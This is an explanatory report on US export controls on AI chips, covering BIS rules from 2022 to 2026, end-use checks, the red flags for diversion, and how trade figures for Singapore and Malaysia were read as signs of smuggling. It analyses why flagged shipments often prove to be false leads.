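# False leads in the search for smuggled AI chips: end-use checks, smuggling cases and what a flagged shipment proves

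## What the chip controls forbid and what counts as a false lead

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the best-known ones: the H100, the H200 with its larger and faster memory, and the H20, a weakened version for the Chinese market. Sellers ship them singly or inside servers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the stronger ones, mainly to hold back China's military and its most advanced AI work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, along with other export controls on goods with both civil and military uses.

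Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use not permitted under the terms of its export. Diverted goods often pass through a third country, but so does a lot of legitimate trade. Transshipment, which means sending goods to their destination through an intermediary country, breaks no rule in itself.

A flag is any sign that leads an authority or a seller to look more closely at a shipment or buyer. A false lead is a flag on a shipment or buyer that had broken no rule. Whether a flag is a false lead depends on which rules applied at the time, and the rules have changed a lot.

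### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from Nvidia, from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or through middlemen. The middlemen include a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which sell mostly to resellers. The resellers are many small firms around the world. The chips end up in a data center, whose operator may use them or rent them out to someone else.

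A small, little-known company that orders expensive servers for an unnamed client could be a smuggler's front or an ordinary reseller.

The length of the supply chain also affects who is liable. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. BIS guidance strengthens this standard by requiring sellers to inquire when a deal shows warning signs, a duty they cannot escape by deliberately not looking. Foreign resellers are liable too, but enforcing the law against them takes a civil penalty imposed from Washington, or an indictment followed by extradition. Chips can therefore reach a forbidden buyer without any American company breaking the law.

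### When a shipment needs a license

The rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which goods change hands within a foreign country. People commonly call all three "exports". In-country transfers are easy to forget and hard to detect in trade data. For example, a reseller in Bangkok that passes a rack of servers to the firm next door may have broken US law without creating a customs record.

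Whether a movement needs a license depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. The regulations sort countries into groups, and the important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, for export purposes, Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The buyer's nationality follows its ultimate parent company, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm counts as a Chinese buyer. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Exporters also need a license to send specified items to foreign parties on BIS's public Entity List, and BIS usually refuses it.

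The rules on ownership can change too. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended the extension until November 2026. A subsidiary could therefore go from permitted to restricted and back in one autumn with no change in its owners, business or orders.

### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

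The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022, with license requirements for all of China. The next round, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023), kept those requirements (National Law Review, 2023) and took effect on 17 November 2023. It extended the controls to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the earlier limits, and to more destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

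The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted the world into three tiers with different license requirements, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS did not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Anyone judging a shipment from that period only by the text of the regulations would find violations that BIS had said it would not pursue.

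The H20 restriction came in April 2025. Until then Nvidia could sell the chip to China without a license.

A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 15 January 2026, relaxed the controls on the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The seller had to certify that US customers would not wait longer as a result, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau would total no more than half of its shipments to US customers. An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States. The relaxation covered only exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still applied to reexports from a third country and to sales to a Chinese-headquartered company's site in, say, Malaysia. The lawful route for chips made in Taiwan therefore ran through the United States, where they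 were subject to a 25 percent tariff before being exported again.

By late August 2026 the first licensed H200s had reached China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each approved company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing limited imports because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. If the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a small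 fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not booked most of that stock as sales in the quarter, or one of the figures is wrong.

The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It formally removes the Diffusion Rule and adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

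### One crate, three dates

In March 2025, a seller could ship H20 chips to an internet company in Shanghai without a license. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now required one, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The same shipment in May would have been a violation without a license. From August, the US government granted licenses for some H20 sales to particular Chinese customers, so the shipment could have been lawful again in September if a license covered it.

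Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the requirement arrived, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. A trade table with a single line for April 2025 would mix days before the requirement, when H20 sales were unrestricted, with days after it. The government gave the order directly to Nvidia, and the public learned of it about a week later from the company's securities filing, so an outside analyst could not have known during those days which rule applied.

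### Five ways a flag can end

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer, either before export (a pre-license check) or after it (a post-shipment verification). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, for controlled goods of every kind, and all but 54 took place after shipment. Officials rate a check favorable if they find things in order, unfavorable if they find signs of a violation, and unverified if they could not complete it. If a check cannot confirm that a foreign party is legitimate, BIS may put that party on its public Unverified List.

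Those ratings record what officials concluded, not what happened to the chips. Combining the two gives five possible outcomes for a flag.

A flagged shipment may be innocent even when it looks bad. The H200s in Hong Kong are an example, if the reports about them are right. Anyone who saw only the freight records would be alarmed by hundreds of thousands of restricted chips piled up in a transshipment hub next to the mainland. But the chips were reportedly held up because Beijing hadn't approved their import, not because they lacked a US license.

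A flagged shipment may be lawful but unwelcome. For years the rules required a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but did not specifically control foreign data centers that bought the chips themselves and rented the computing power to the same company. Many in Washington disliked this, and the November 2026 rule targets it. The rule requires a license when the seller knows that a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered customers with computing power above 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product, are exempt. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.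 The control also covers chips whose use changes after export, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant next year may need a license for chips it already has.

Most of the older rentals seem to have been lawful, but the new rule makes assertions about their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", and BIS had already issued a policy statement in May 2025 on controls that "may apply" to chips used to train AI models. By the strict definition, a flag on a lawful rental is a false lead, but an official worried mainly about how much computing power Chinese AI companies have would call it a useful discovery. Much of the disagreement over how often flags are wrong is about whether to count these rentals as false leads.

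A flagged shipment may be a violation. A conviction or a settlement with admissions is good evidence of one, but an indictment is only an accusation. Violations also vary a great deal, from misapplying the rules to using a shell company with forged papers. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports. According to Miller & Chevalier, its compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test to machines assembled in South Korea.

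A lead may never be resolved if the buyer has closed, inspectors cannot get in, or a foreign company holds the records and has no reason to hand them over. Avellar and Grunewald think tracking chips once a foreign firm owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

A flagged shipment may also receive a false clearance, in which a check finds everything in order although the goods are gone. US prosecutors allege something close to this in a 2026 case against three men linked to Super Micro, saying that non-working replicas stood in for servers already shipped to China. In a false clearance, unlike a false lead, the suspicion was right, but the two look the same in the statistics.

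### Why "not proved" is not "innocent"

A case can collapse, or never start, for reasons unrelated to where the chips are. Prosecutors may be sure that a reseller's servers went to China but be unable to show that the American seller knew, or the evidence may be in a country that will not share it. The seller may then avoid conviction even though the shipment was diverted. But an open case isn't proof of smuggling, because honest companies also move offices, lose records and refuse visitors.

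Unresolved cases make any single false-lead rate suspect. Counting them all as innocent makes the rate too high if some were diversions, and counting them all as diversions makes it too low if some were not. Leaving them out is safe only if they resemble the cases that officials settled. There is little reason to expect that, since a buyer with something to hide has more reason to obstruct an inspection.

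A flag's predictive value is the share of flagged shipments that really were diverted. It depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all shipments that are diverted. If diversion is rare, honest buyers far outnumber smugglers, so even a sign that is quite good at spotting smugglers can have a low predictive value. It may flag only a small fraction of honest buyers, but they can still outnumber the smugglers it catches. On a route where diversion is common, the same sign would usually be right.

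No public dataset gives either number for AI chips. The BIS count of end-use checks covers all controlled goods. BIS also chooses whom to visit, so the share of checks with bad results would not be the base rate even for controlled goods as a whole.

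## How a shipment comes to be flagged

Most flags come from paperwork. At BIS, analysts called export compliance specialists look for risky shipments and buyers, and export control officers then visit the buyers the specialists pick. The specialists work from shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Banks, sellers and rival companies also send in leads. Each source covers part of a deal, and few show where the chips are now.

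### Shipping, license and customs records

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder has to file the shipment's details electronically. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can see these filings, but the public can't. A specialist can use a filing to check whether the parties, quantity and destination match the license, or to spot an unlikely buyer, such as a furniture importer that has bought 400 servers.

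But a filing contains only what the exporter declared, and it isn't updated if the buyer later resells the servers. A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Malaysia never passes through the United States, so it has no US export filing, even though US law may cover it. Filings also show the total a buyer has received, which may differ a lot from what the buyer still has.

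License applications go into more detail about who will use the goods and why. BIS processed 37,943 of them in fiscal 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the applications cover only people who asked for permission, so a smuggler who names a false destination where no license is needed will never appear in them.

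The license information is also scattered. BIS handles applications in one system and sends them to the Defense, Energy and State departments through another. It keeps its background reports on foreign companies on a separate classified site. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know whether such a report exists. One office can therefore have good reason to suspect a buyer while another reviews the same buyer without knowing that reason.

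Foreign customs records can show onward shipments that US filings miss. But their product codes cover broad types of goods, so an entry for servers may not distinguish H100 machines from ordinary web servers. The records also leave out sales within a country, and national totals don't identify individual buyers.

Intelligence can link a buyer to a military institute, for example, even when the paperwork looks clean. Specialists told the Inspector General's auditors that other offices in BIS gave them names of companies for intelligence-related checks. BIS confirmed that it had no standard procedure for the steps they described. Outsiders can't judge how reliable those leads were.

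### Sellers, competitors and the press

A seller has the purchase order, the invoice, the delivery address and perhaps a signed statement about who will use the chips. Most of this comes from the customer, who may be lying. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low and think these checks alone would work mainly against less sophisticated smugglers. They rate deeper checks on a customer's ownership more highly, but these happen before the sale and can't show what happens afterward.

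Companies also report their own possible violations. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said in May 2023 that the bureau had received close to 500 such disclosures the previous year, a record. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023), he said that BIS had closed about 93 percent of disclosures over five fiscal years with a warning letter or a no-action letter. A warning letter can follow a real but minor violation, so the 93 percent figure is not a false-lead rate. Disclosure counts from before and after January 2024 are not directly comparable, because BIS asked companies that month to bundle minor violations into one submission per quarter.

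A company can report a competitor too. If the tip leads to enforcement, BIS will count it in the company's favor in any future case against the company, even an unrelated one. Competitors may know things that no database contains, such as which customer they turned away last month and who supplied it instead. But they also gain from a rival's trouble, and they may not know that the rival had a license. Axelrod said in early 2024 that BIS was getting more disclosures about other firms' misconduct than ever, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Announces Self Disclosure Updates*, but he didn't say how many there were or what share led to cases.

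Reporters can find sellers and stockpiles that don't appear in official records. But they usually can't see the export filing or the license, so a lawful stockpile can look like smuggling. The H200s in Hong Kong seem to be an example.

### Bank reports

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Until 2022 they had no standard way to mark a report as related to export controls, so BIS analysts had to search for relevant reports among huge numbers of unrelated ones. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS introduced a key term for marking reports of suspected evasion of the Russia controls. In November 2023 they added a second term for the rest of the world, which covers advanced semiconductors (Export Compliance Daily, *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads*, 2023). The agencies told banks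 to look for customers who overpay, who change the payment route at the last minute or whose phone number doesn't match their country.

A bank sees the payment and the names of the parties, and sometimes an invoice or a shipping document, but rarely the goods. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* covers 333 reports with the Russia key term, filed between June 2022 and July 2023. In most cases the transaction details didn't specify the item, and the bank worked out the customer's industry from its own research. This seriously limits banks' ability to spot AI chip purchases, because a payment for "computer equipment" could be for H100s or office laptops.

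The 333 reports described almost $1 billion of suspicious activity. This total isn't an estimate of illegal trade, because it can include attempted payments that never went through and reports that amend earlier ones. Some of the transactions date from as far back as April 2016, before the strict Russia controls of February 2022, so some of the money may have paid for trade that was lawful at the time.

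In May 2023, Axelrod said that one in three reports with the Russia key term had been "directly useful and actioned by us in some way", which he called well above average for bank reports. This is the nearest thing to a success rate, but "actioned" could mean any of the outcomes FinCEN mentions: new investigations, help with existing ones, seizures and additions to the Entity List. The third that were actioned might include a report that added one bank account to an old case, and leave out a report that nobody had got to yet. So the figure doesn't give the share of reports that were right, and the other two-thirds weren't necessarily false leads.

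The IRS, the US tax agency, reports that 11.7 percent of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 began directly with a filing under the bank-reporting law. This figure can't give a false-lead rate either, because it leaves out filings that led to no investigation. A similar figure from BIS would at least show how much export enforcement depends on banks, but BIS does not seem to publish one.

### The red flags for AI chips

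In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave sellers a list of eleven warning signs specific to AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A satisfactory explanation from the buyer can resolve a warning sign. BIS did not give weights or error rates for the signs.

Two of the flags concern the buyer's history. One covers customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. The other covers customers that did, but have bought far more since. Together they cover almost everyone who is buying more than in 2022. The flags make sense because smugglers needed new channels once the controls began. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the boom that followed created many honest new buyers, such as cloud start-ups founded in 2023, which would show the first flag on their first order.

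BIS also tells sellers to check whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, a due-diligence step separate from the eleven flags. A company incorporated after that date can't have bought chips before it, so a seller who treats the late incorporation and the lack of earlier purchases as two warnings is counting the same fact twice.

Several flags concern addresses. A home address counts only if the order is too big for personal use and the buyer names no other place for the chips, so a founder working from a spare room can resolve the flag by naming the data center. An end user whose address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company is harder to judge, because holding companies often register at their lawyers' address and a start-up that rents space in someone else's data center may not have an office. BIS also warns about an address that matches or resembles that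 of a party on a US restricted list. Unrelated tenants of the same tower would trigger this flag, and so would firms that used the same registration agent.

Little or no online presence is another warning sign, as are suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a website. But a reseller with a few regular corporate clients may hardly need a website, and a smuggler can put up a decent one in an afternoon.

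A seller also has reason to worry if it can't find out where the chips will go or who ultimately owns the buyer. Distributors often buy for stock before they have a customer, so they may not know the final address. BIS's suggested customer questions allow for this by letting a buyer answer that it will keep the chips in stock, resell them or rent out computing power. If the buyer plans to resell them, BIS suggests asking for the next customer's name and address. A reseller that has a customer but won't name it therefore looks more suspicious than a distributor buying for stock. Similarly, a private investment fund may have ordinary reasons for a complicated ownership structure, but a refusal to name the parent company's country is harder to excuse.

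A related flag covers recipients with no obvious need for many AI chips, such as banks, mail centers and freight forwarders. A forwarder may be collecting the goods for someone else, and a bank may be financing the purchase. Another flag is closer to a reminder about the law. It covers any purchaser in a country where advanced chips need a license, so an approved Chinese buyer of H200s could trigger it.

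The flag about electricity is probably the hardest for a shell company to avoid. It applies when a data center does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the order. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 servers need around 10 megawatts before cooling. Honest buyers can fail this test if their building isn't finished, or if they ordered early because they expected a long wait for chips. BIS recommends site visits or independent auditors because a smuggler can pass the test by using the name of a real data center. Large operators will attract attention even if they are honest, because BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that have 10 megawatts or more for advanced chips and so could train AI models for Chinese companies.

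The last flag applies to cloud providers that do not or cannot confirm that they have no users headquartered in China. Even if a provider does have such a user, the flag could be a false lead, because the user may have rented the chips lawfully.

An honest start-up could easily show five of these signs just because it is new: no purchase history, a thin website, a virtual office, an unfinished data center and customers it hasn't signed yet. Counting each flag as separate evidence would make the company look much more suspicious than it should, while an established smuggler with a real office might show only one flag.

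### How BIS specialists choose

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 audit covers end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It describes the staff and systems BIS used for end-use checks in those years, but it doesn't measure BIS's work on AI chips. The auditors interviewed all eight specialists responsible for choosing the checks and reviewed 157 of the 676 checks that officers carried out.

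The specialists searched millions of shipping records a year, mostly by hand, a job that a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". They ran filtered queries in several systems and compared the results, often in spreadsheets. The software couldn't pick out shipments by risk. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to run certain queries, so experienced colleagues pulled the data and gave it to them in spreadsheets.

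Each year BIS issues a document that sets out which transactions deserve priority. The auditors wrote that most of the specialists did not know about it or use it. Elsewhere in the audit, they wrote more cautiously that most did not indicate whether they used it and that one was not familiar with it. Either way, the specialists were not consistently using it to guide their work. Some specialists checked whether the parties had violated the rules before, while others didn't mention doing so.

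They also disagreed about how far back to look. One searched for transactions 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. BIS's priorities document set no period. Searching further back can catch a buyer who places only one modest order a year, but the buyer of an older shipment may have closed or lawfully sold the goods by the time an officer visits. It can also include shipments made before the rules existed. For AI chips, a five-year search in December 2026 would begin ten months before the first broad controls.

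None of the eight carried out a risk assessment to decide which transactions to check or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. Their supervisors said they reviewed the data for accuracy, but did not mention comparing the choices with BIS's priorities. Specialists received news of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email.

The same Inspector General had made a similar criticism in 2020, finding that BIS specialists used different methods to select transactions. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data into the case system and had too little detail to help anyone choose a shipment.

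### Why the flags have no hit rates

Suppose specialists choose 100 shipments to check, 50 because the buyer has a virtual office and 50 because the buyer's orders have suddenly jumped. Officers find violations in 20 of them. Those violations might split 10 and 10 between the two groups, or 19 and 1. In the second case, one flag would be right 38 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. Without a record of why specialists chose each shipment, nobody can tell which split occurred.

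BIS's case system, IMS-R, may hold some general reason for each check, since BIS has a guide called *Reasons for Opening End-Use Checks in IMS-R*. A general reason wouldn't be enough to reconstruct which signs a specialist saw, which ones they looked for and didn't find, or why they passed over a similar shipment. The auditors also found that the system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks, though specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of them.

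Better notes would solve only part of the problem, since they would still describe only the shipments that specialists picked. To learn how often buyers with virtual offices are involved in smuggling, BIS would have to check a random sample of them. It would also have to check some shipments with no flags to learn what smuggling the flags miss.

BIS has little capacity to check randomly chosen shipments. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reports that BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal 2020 to 2024, out of 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. Using some of those checks on random shipments would mean fewer visits to buyers that BIS already suspects.

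### BIS's reply and its resources

In its reply to the May audit, BIS objected to comparing its checks with total exports, because most US exports fall outside its authority and others, such as farm goods, carry too little risk to justify a visit. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the one-in-14,600 figure. But BIS did not say how many shipments would be worth checking.

BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations. One was to define a method for choosing targets and record the analysis behind each choice, which would let BIS start calculating hit rates. BIS rejected a cost study of automated tools because it was already working on such tools, "pending available funding", and the auditors accepted this. It also refused to work out an appropriate number of high-risk shipments to check, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush. The auditors replied that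 BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

BIS defended its specialists by noting that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks had ended as unfavorable or unverified. The specialists clearly found problems, but without a random sample for comparison, the figure doesn't show how much better their choices were than chance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also blamed a lack of resources. In the period the auditors examined, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* gives an average workload of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, though a later page gives 23 cases. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically have 6 to 10 cases.

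BIS originally designed its case system to track investigations, and it can't merge data from different sources or suggest shipments to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in June that the system also doesn't alert anyone to outstanding checks, so supervisors have to open the records one by one. BIS plans to overhaul its systems rather than add alerts to this one.

The administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million, including funding for 57 new staff to work on enforcement leads and prosecution, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The head of BIS told a House committee in July 2026 that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The testimony, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, describes a plan to increase enforcement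 positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. It is hard to know whether those are the right numbers, since GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016.

In February 2026, BIS's enforcement chief testified that the bureau also wants to buy advanced analytics, which it expects to help produce more investigative leads (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). Unless the new tools are also better at ruling out honest buyers, many of those leads will add to the 19 already waiting for each agent.

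## When national trade figures were read as signs of smuggling

Outsiders can't see export filings, so journalists and researchers looking for smuggled chips have often started with national totals. Two of these looked alarming in early 2025. Singapore accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue, and Malaysia's chip imports in a single month were more than half its total for 2024. Around the same time, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model that rivaled American ones, and many people wondered where it had got the chips.

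### Singapore and the billing address

In the quarter to October 2024, customers with a Singapore billing address accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore has far too few data centers to use a fifth of Nvidia's output, so most of the chips had to be going elsewhere. The figure seemed to fit reports, cited by NBC Washington after DeepSeek's release, that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had bought advanced chips through third parties in Singapore.

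Most of the chips were going somewhere other than Singapore, as Nvidia had already disclosed. *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, quotes a company filing that called shipments to Singapore "insignificant". On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's overall revenue and were mainly for large companies and the government, according to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). The ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) shows that he also confirmed the 22 percent figure for the same quarter and explained that global companies often centralize their billing in one hub.

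The 22 percent billed to Singapore and the 1 percent that physically came there are both shares of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. The foreign minister told the same sitting that "only 1% physically came to Singapore", which a listener could take to mean 1 percent of the chips billed there. As much as 5 percent of those chips (1 divided by 22) could have stayed in Singapore.

Suppose Nvidia sells $100 million of chips in a quarter. An American cloud company's Singapore office pays for $21 million of them, which go to a data center in Ohio. A Singapore bank buys another $1 million worth for its own building there, and customers in other countries buy the rest. Singapore then accounts for 22 percent of sales by billing location but 1 percent by shipping location, even though nobody has smuggled anything.

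Suppose a shell company in Singapore buys $2 million of servers from a reseller in Taiwan and sends them to Shenzhen. Nvidia sold those chips to a Taiwanese server builder, so Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue stays at 22 percent. Smuggling through Singapore may therefore not change the billing figure, which can also be high without any smuggling.

Nvidia's later disclosures support the innocent explanation. In the quarter to 27 July 2025, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore, again 22 percent of its revenue. It said that orders from US-based customers made up over 99 percent of the Singapore revenue from export-controlled data center chips, and its finance chief said much the same on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). But the 99 percent figure covers only February to July 2025, not the 2024 quarter that aroused suspicion. A US-based customer also may not use the chips itself,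 since Nvidia's direct customers include server builders and distributors.

Later in 2025 Nvidia began sorting its revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $23.7 billion billed to Singapore in the fiscal year to January 2025. For the same year, Nvidia's *Segment Information* shows a total of only $4.4 billion from customers headquartered in all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China. At least $19 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore therefore came from companies based in one of those three places.

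Nvidia's sales to China for the year were $17.1 billion when counted by billing address and $25.0 billion when counted by headquarters. So Chinese-headquartered companies had at least $7.9 billion of purchases billed outside China. This is a better lead than the 22 percent, because the license requirement depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. But the total covers all of Nvidia's products, including H20s and most gaming chips, which needed no license at the time. It may also include chips that Lenovo bought for servers it sells around the world.

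By late 2026, the 22 percent was very weak evidence of smuggling. That doesn't clear every company in Singapore. Prosecutors there have brought a criminal fraud case over server sales, and BIS included the country in its November 2026 license requirement. Tan's figure also doesn't show where the chips that never came to Singapore went. Tan told parliament that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it will investigate companies that use deception to evade them.

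### How much Malaysia's building boom can explain

The Malaysian figures are harder to dismiss, because they count goods that were supposed to arrive in the country. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported imports of $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the family of chips that includes Nvidia's accelerators. The numbers came from Taiwanese government data relayed in a post on X.

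Other outlets reported the rise as a percentage, and their figures varied widely. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* compared Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 with those a year earlier. Compared with March 2023, the rise was about 55,000 percent. Quartz reported a rise of over 3,400 percent in Malaysia's imports of advanced GPUs in early 2025. The bigger percentages mostly reflect how little Malaysia used to buy. In March 2023 Taiwan sold it $3.4 million of computer systems, enough for about 11 AI servers at $300,000 each. The dollar amounts for March 2025 also differ, with Tom's Hardware reporting $1.87 billion and TrendForce $2.40 billion, though both cite Taiwan's trade administration.

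Malaysia was certainly building data centers. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by a regional economic research office, attributes the boom partly to cheap electricity and plentiful water. Singapore also banned new large data centers from 2019 to 2022, which pushed investment across the border into the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor's capacity grew from almost nothing in 2020 to about 400 megawatts in 2024. Malaysia's total capacity grew from 505 megawatts in 2024 to between 860 and 1,000 at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) put Johor alone at over 1,500 megawatts in 2024, but that figure probably includes sites that were planned or under construction.

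A rough calculation suggests that the imports would fit within the capacity Malaysia added in 2025. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, one megawatt can run about 100 servers before cooling, or about $30 million of equipment at an assumed $300,000 each. The $6.45 billion of imports from January to April 2025 would therefore need about 215 megawatts. AMRO's figures imply that Malaysia added 355 to 495 megawatts over the whole year, so four months of imports would fill 43 to 61 percent of it.

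That is a lot, since some of the new space must have gone to ordinary cloud servers, but it is possible. The same spending on more expensive servers would require less power. Buyers also had a reason to order early, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May. But construction could not have absorbed a whole year of imports at April's rate, which would come to about $33 billion and require 1,100 megawatts, more than twice what Malaysia built.

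Some of the chips may have come to Malaysia only for assembly. They would count as Malaysian imports even if the finished servers went to Texas. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's new capacity there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If each rack held four eight-chip servers, April's imports would fill about 2,300 racks, less than half of Super Micro's monthly maximum. But Super Micro may not run the plant at full capacity or fill every rack with AI chips.

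So construction and assembly could each account for most or all of the early 2025 imports. But having room for the servers doesn't prove that they are there, and this calculation is too rough to show it if smugglers had taken one server in ten out of the country.

Export records offer a better test. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, Juniewicz compared two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials, who might tell the US government, but much less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since China doesn't enforce American export controls.

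Lawful trade can also produce a gap like this. Customs agencies often record imports by country of origin but exports by the next known destination. A server assembled in Johor and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's records as an export to Hong Kong. If it contained H20s and left before April 2025, or had no AI chips at all, the sale could have been lawful. Juniewicz is therefore right to say only that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling.

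Malaysia imported $11.3 billion of GPUs in just the first 16 months of the two years. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would equal less than 30 percent of those imports. The gap does not include any smuggling that neither country recorded.

Investigators have documented far less smuggling than the trade figures seemed to show. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher, because it had only a six-month window of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. C4ADS also mentions that one Singapore company, Megaspeed, reportedly had $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025.

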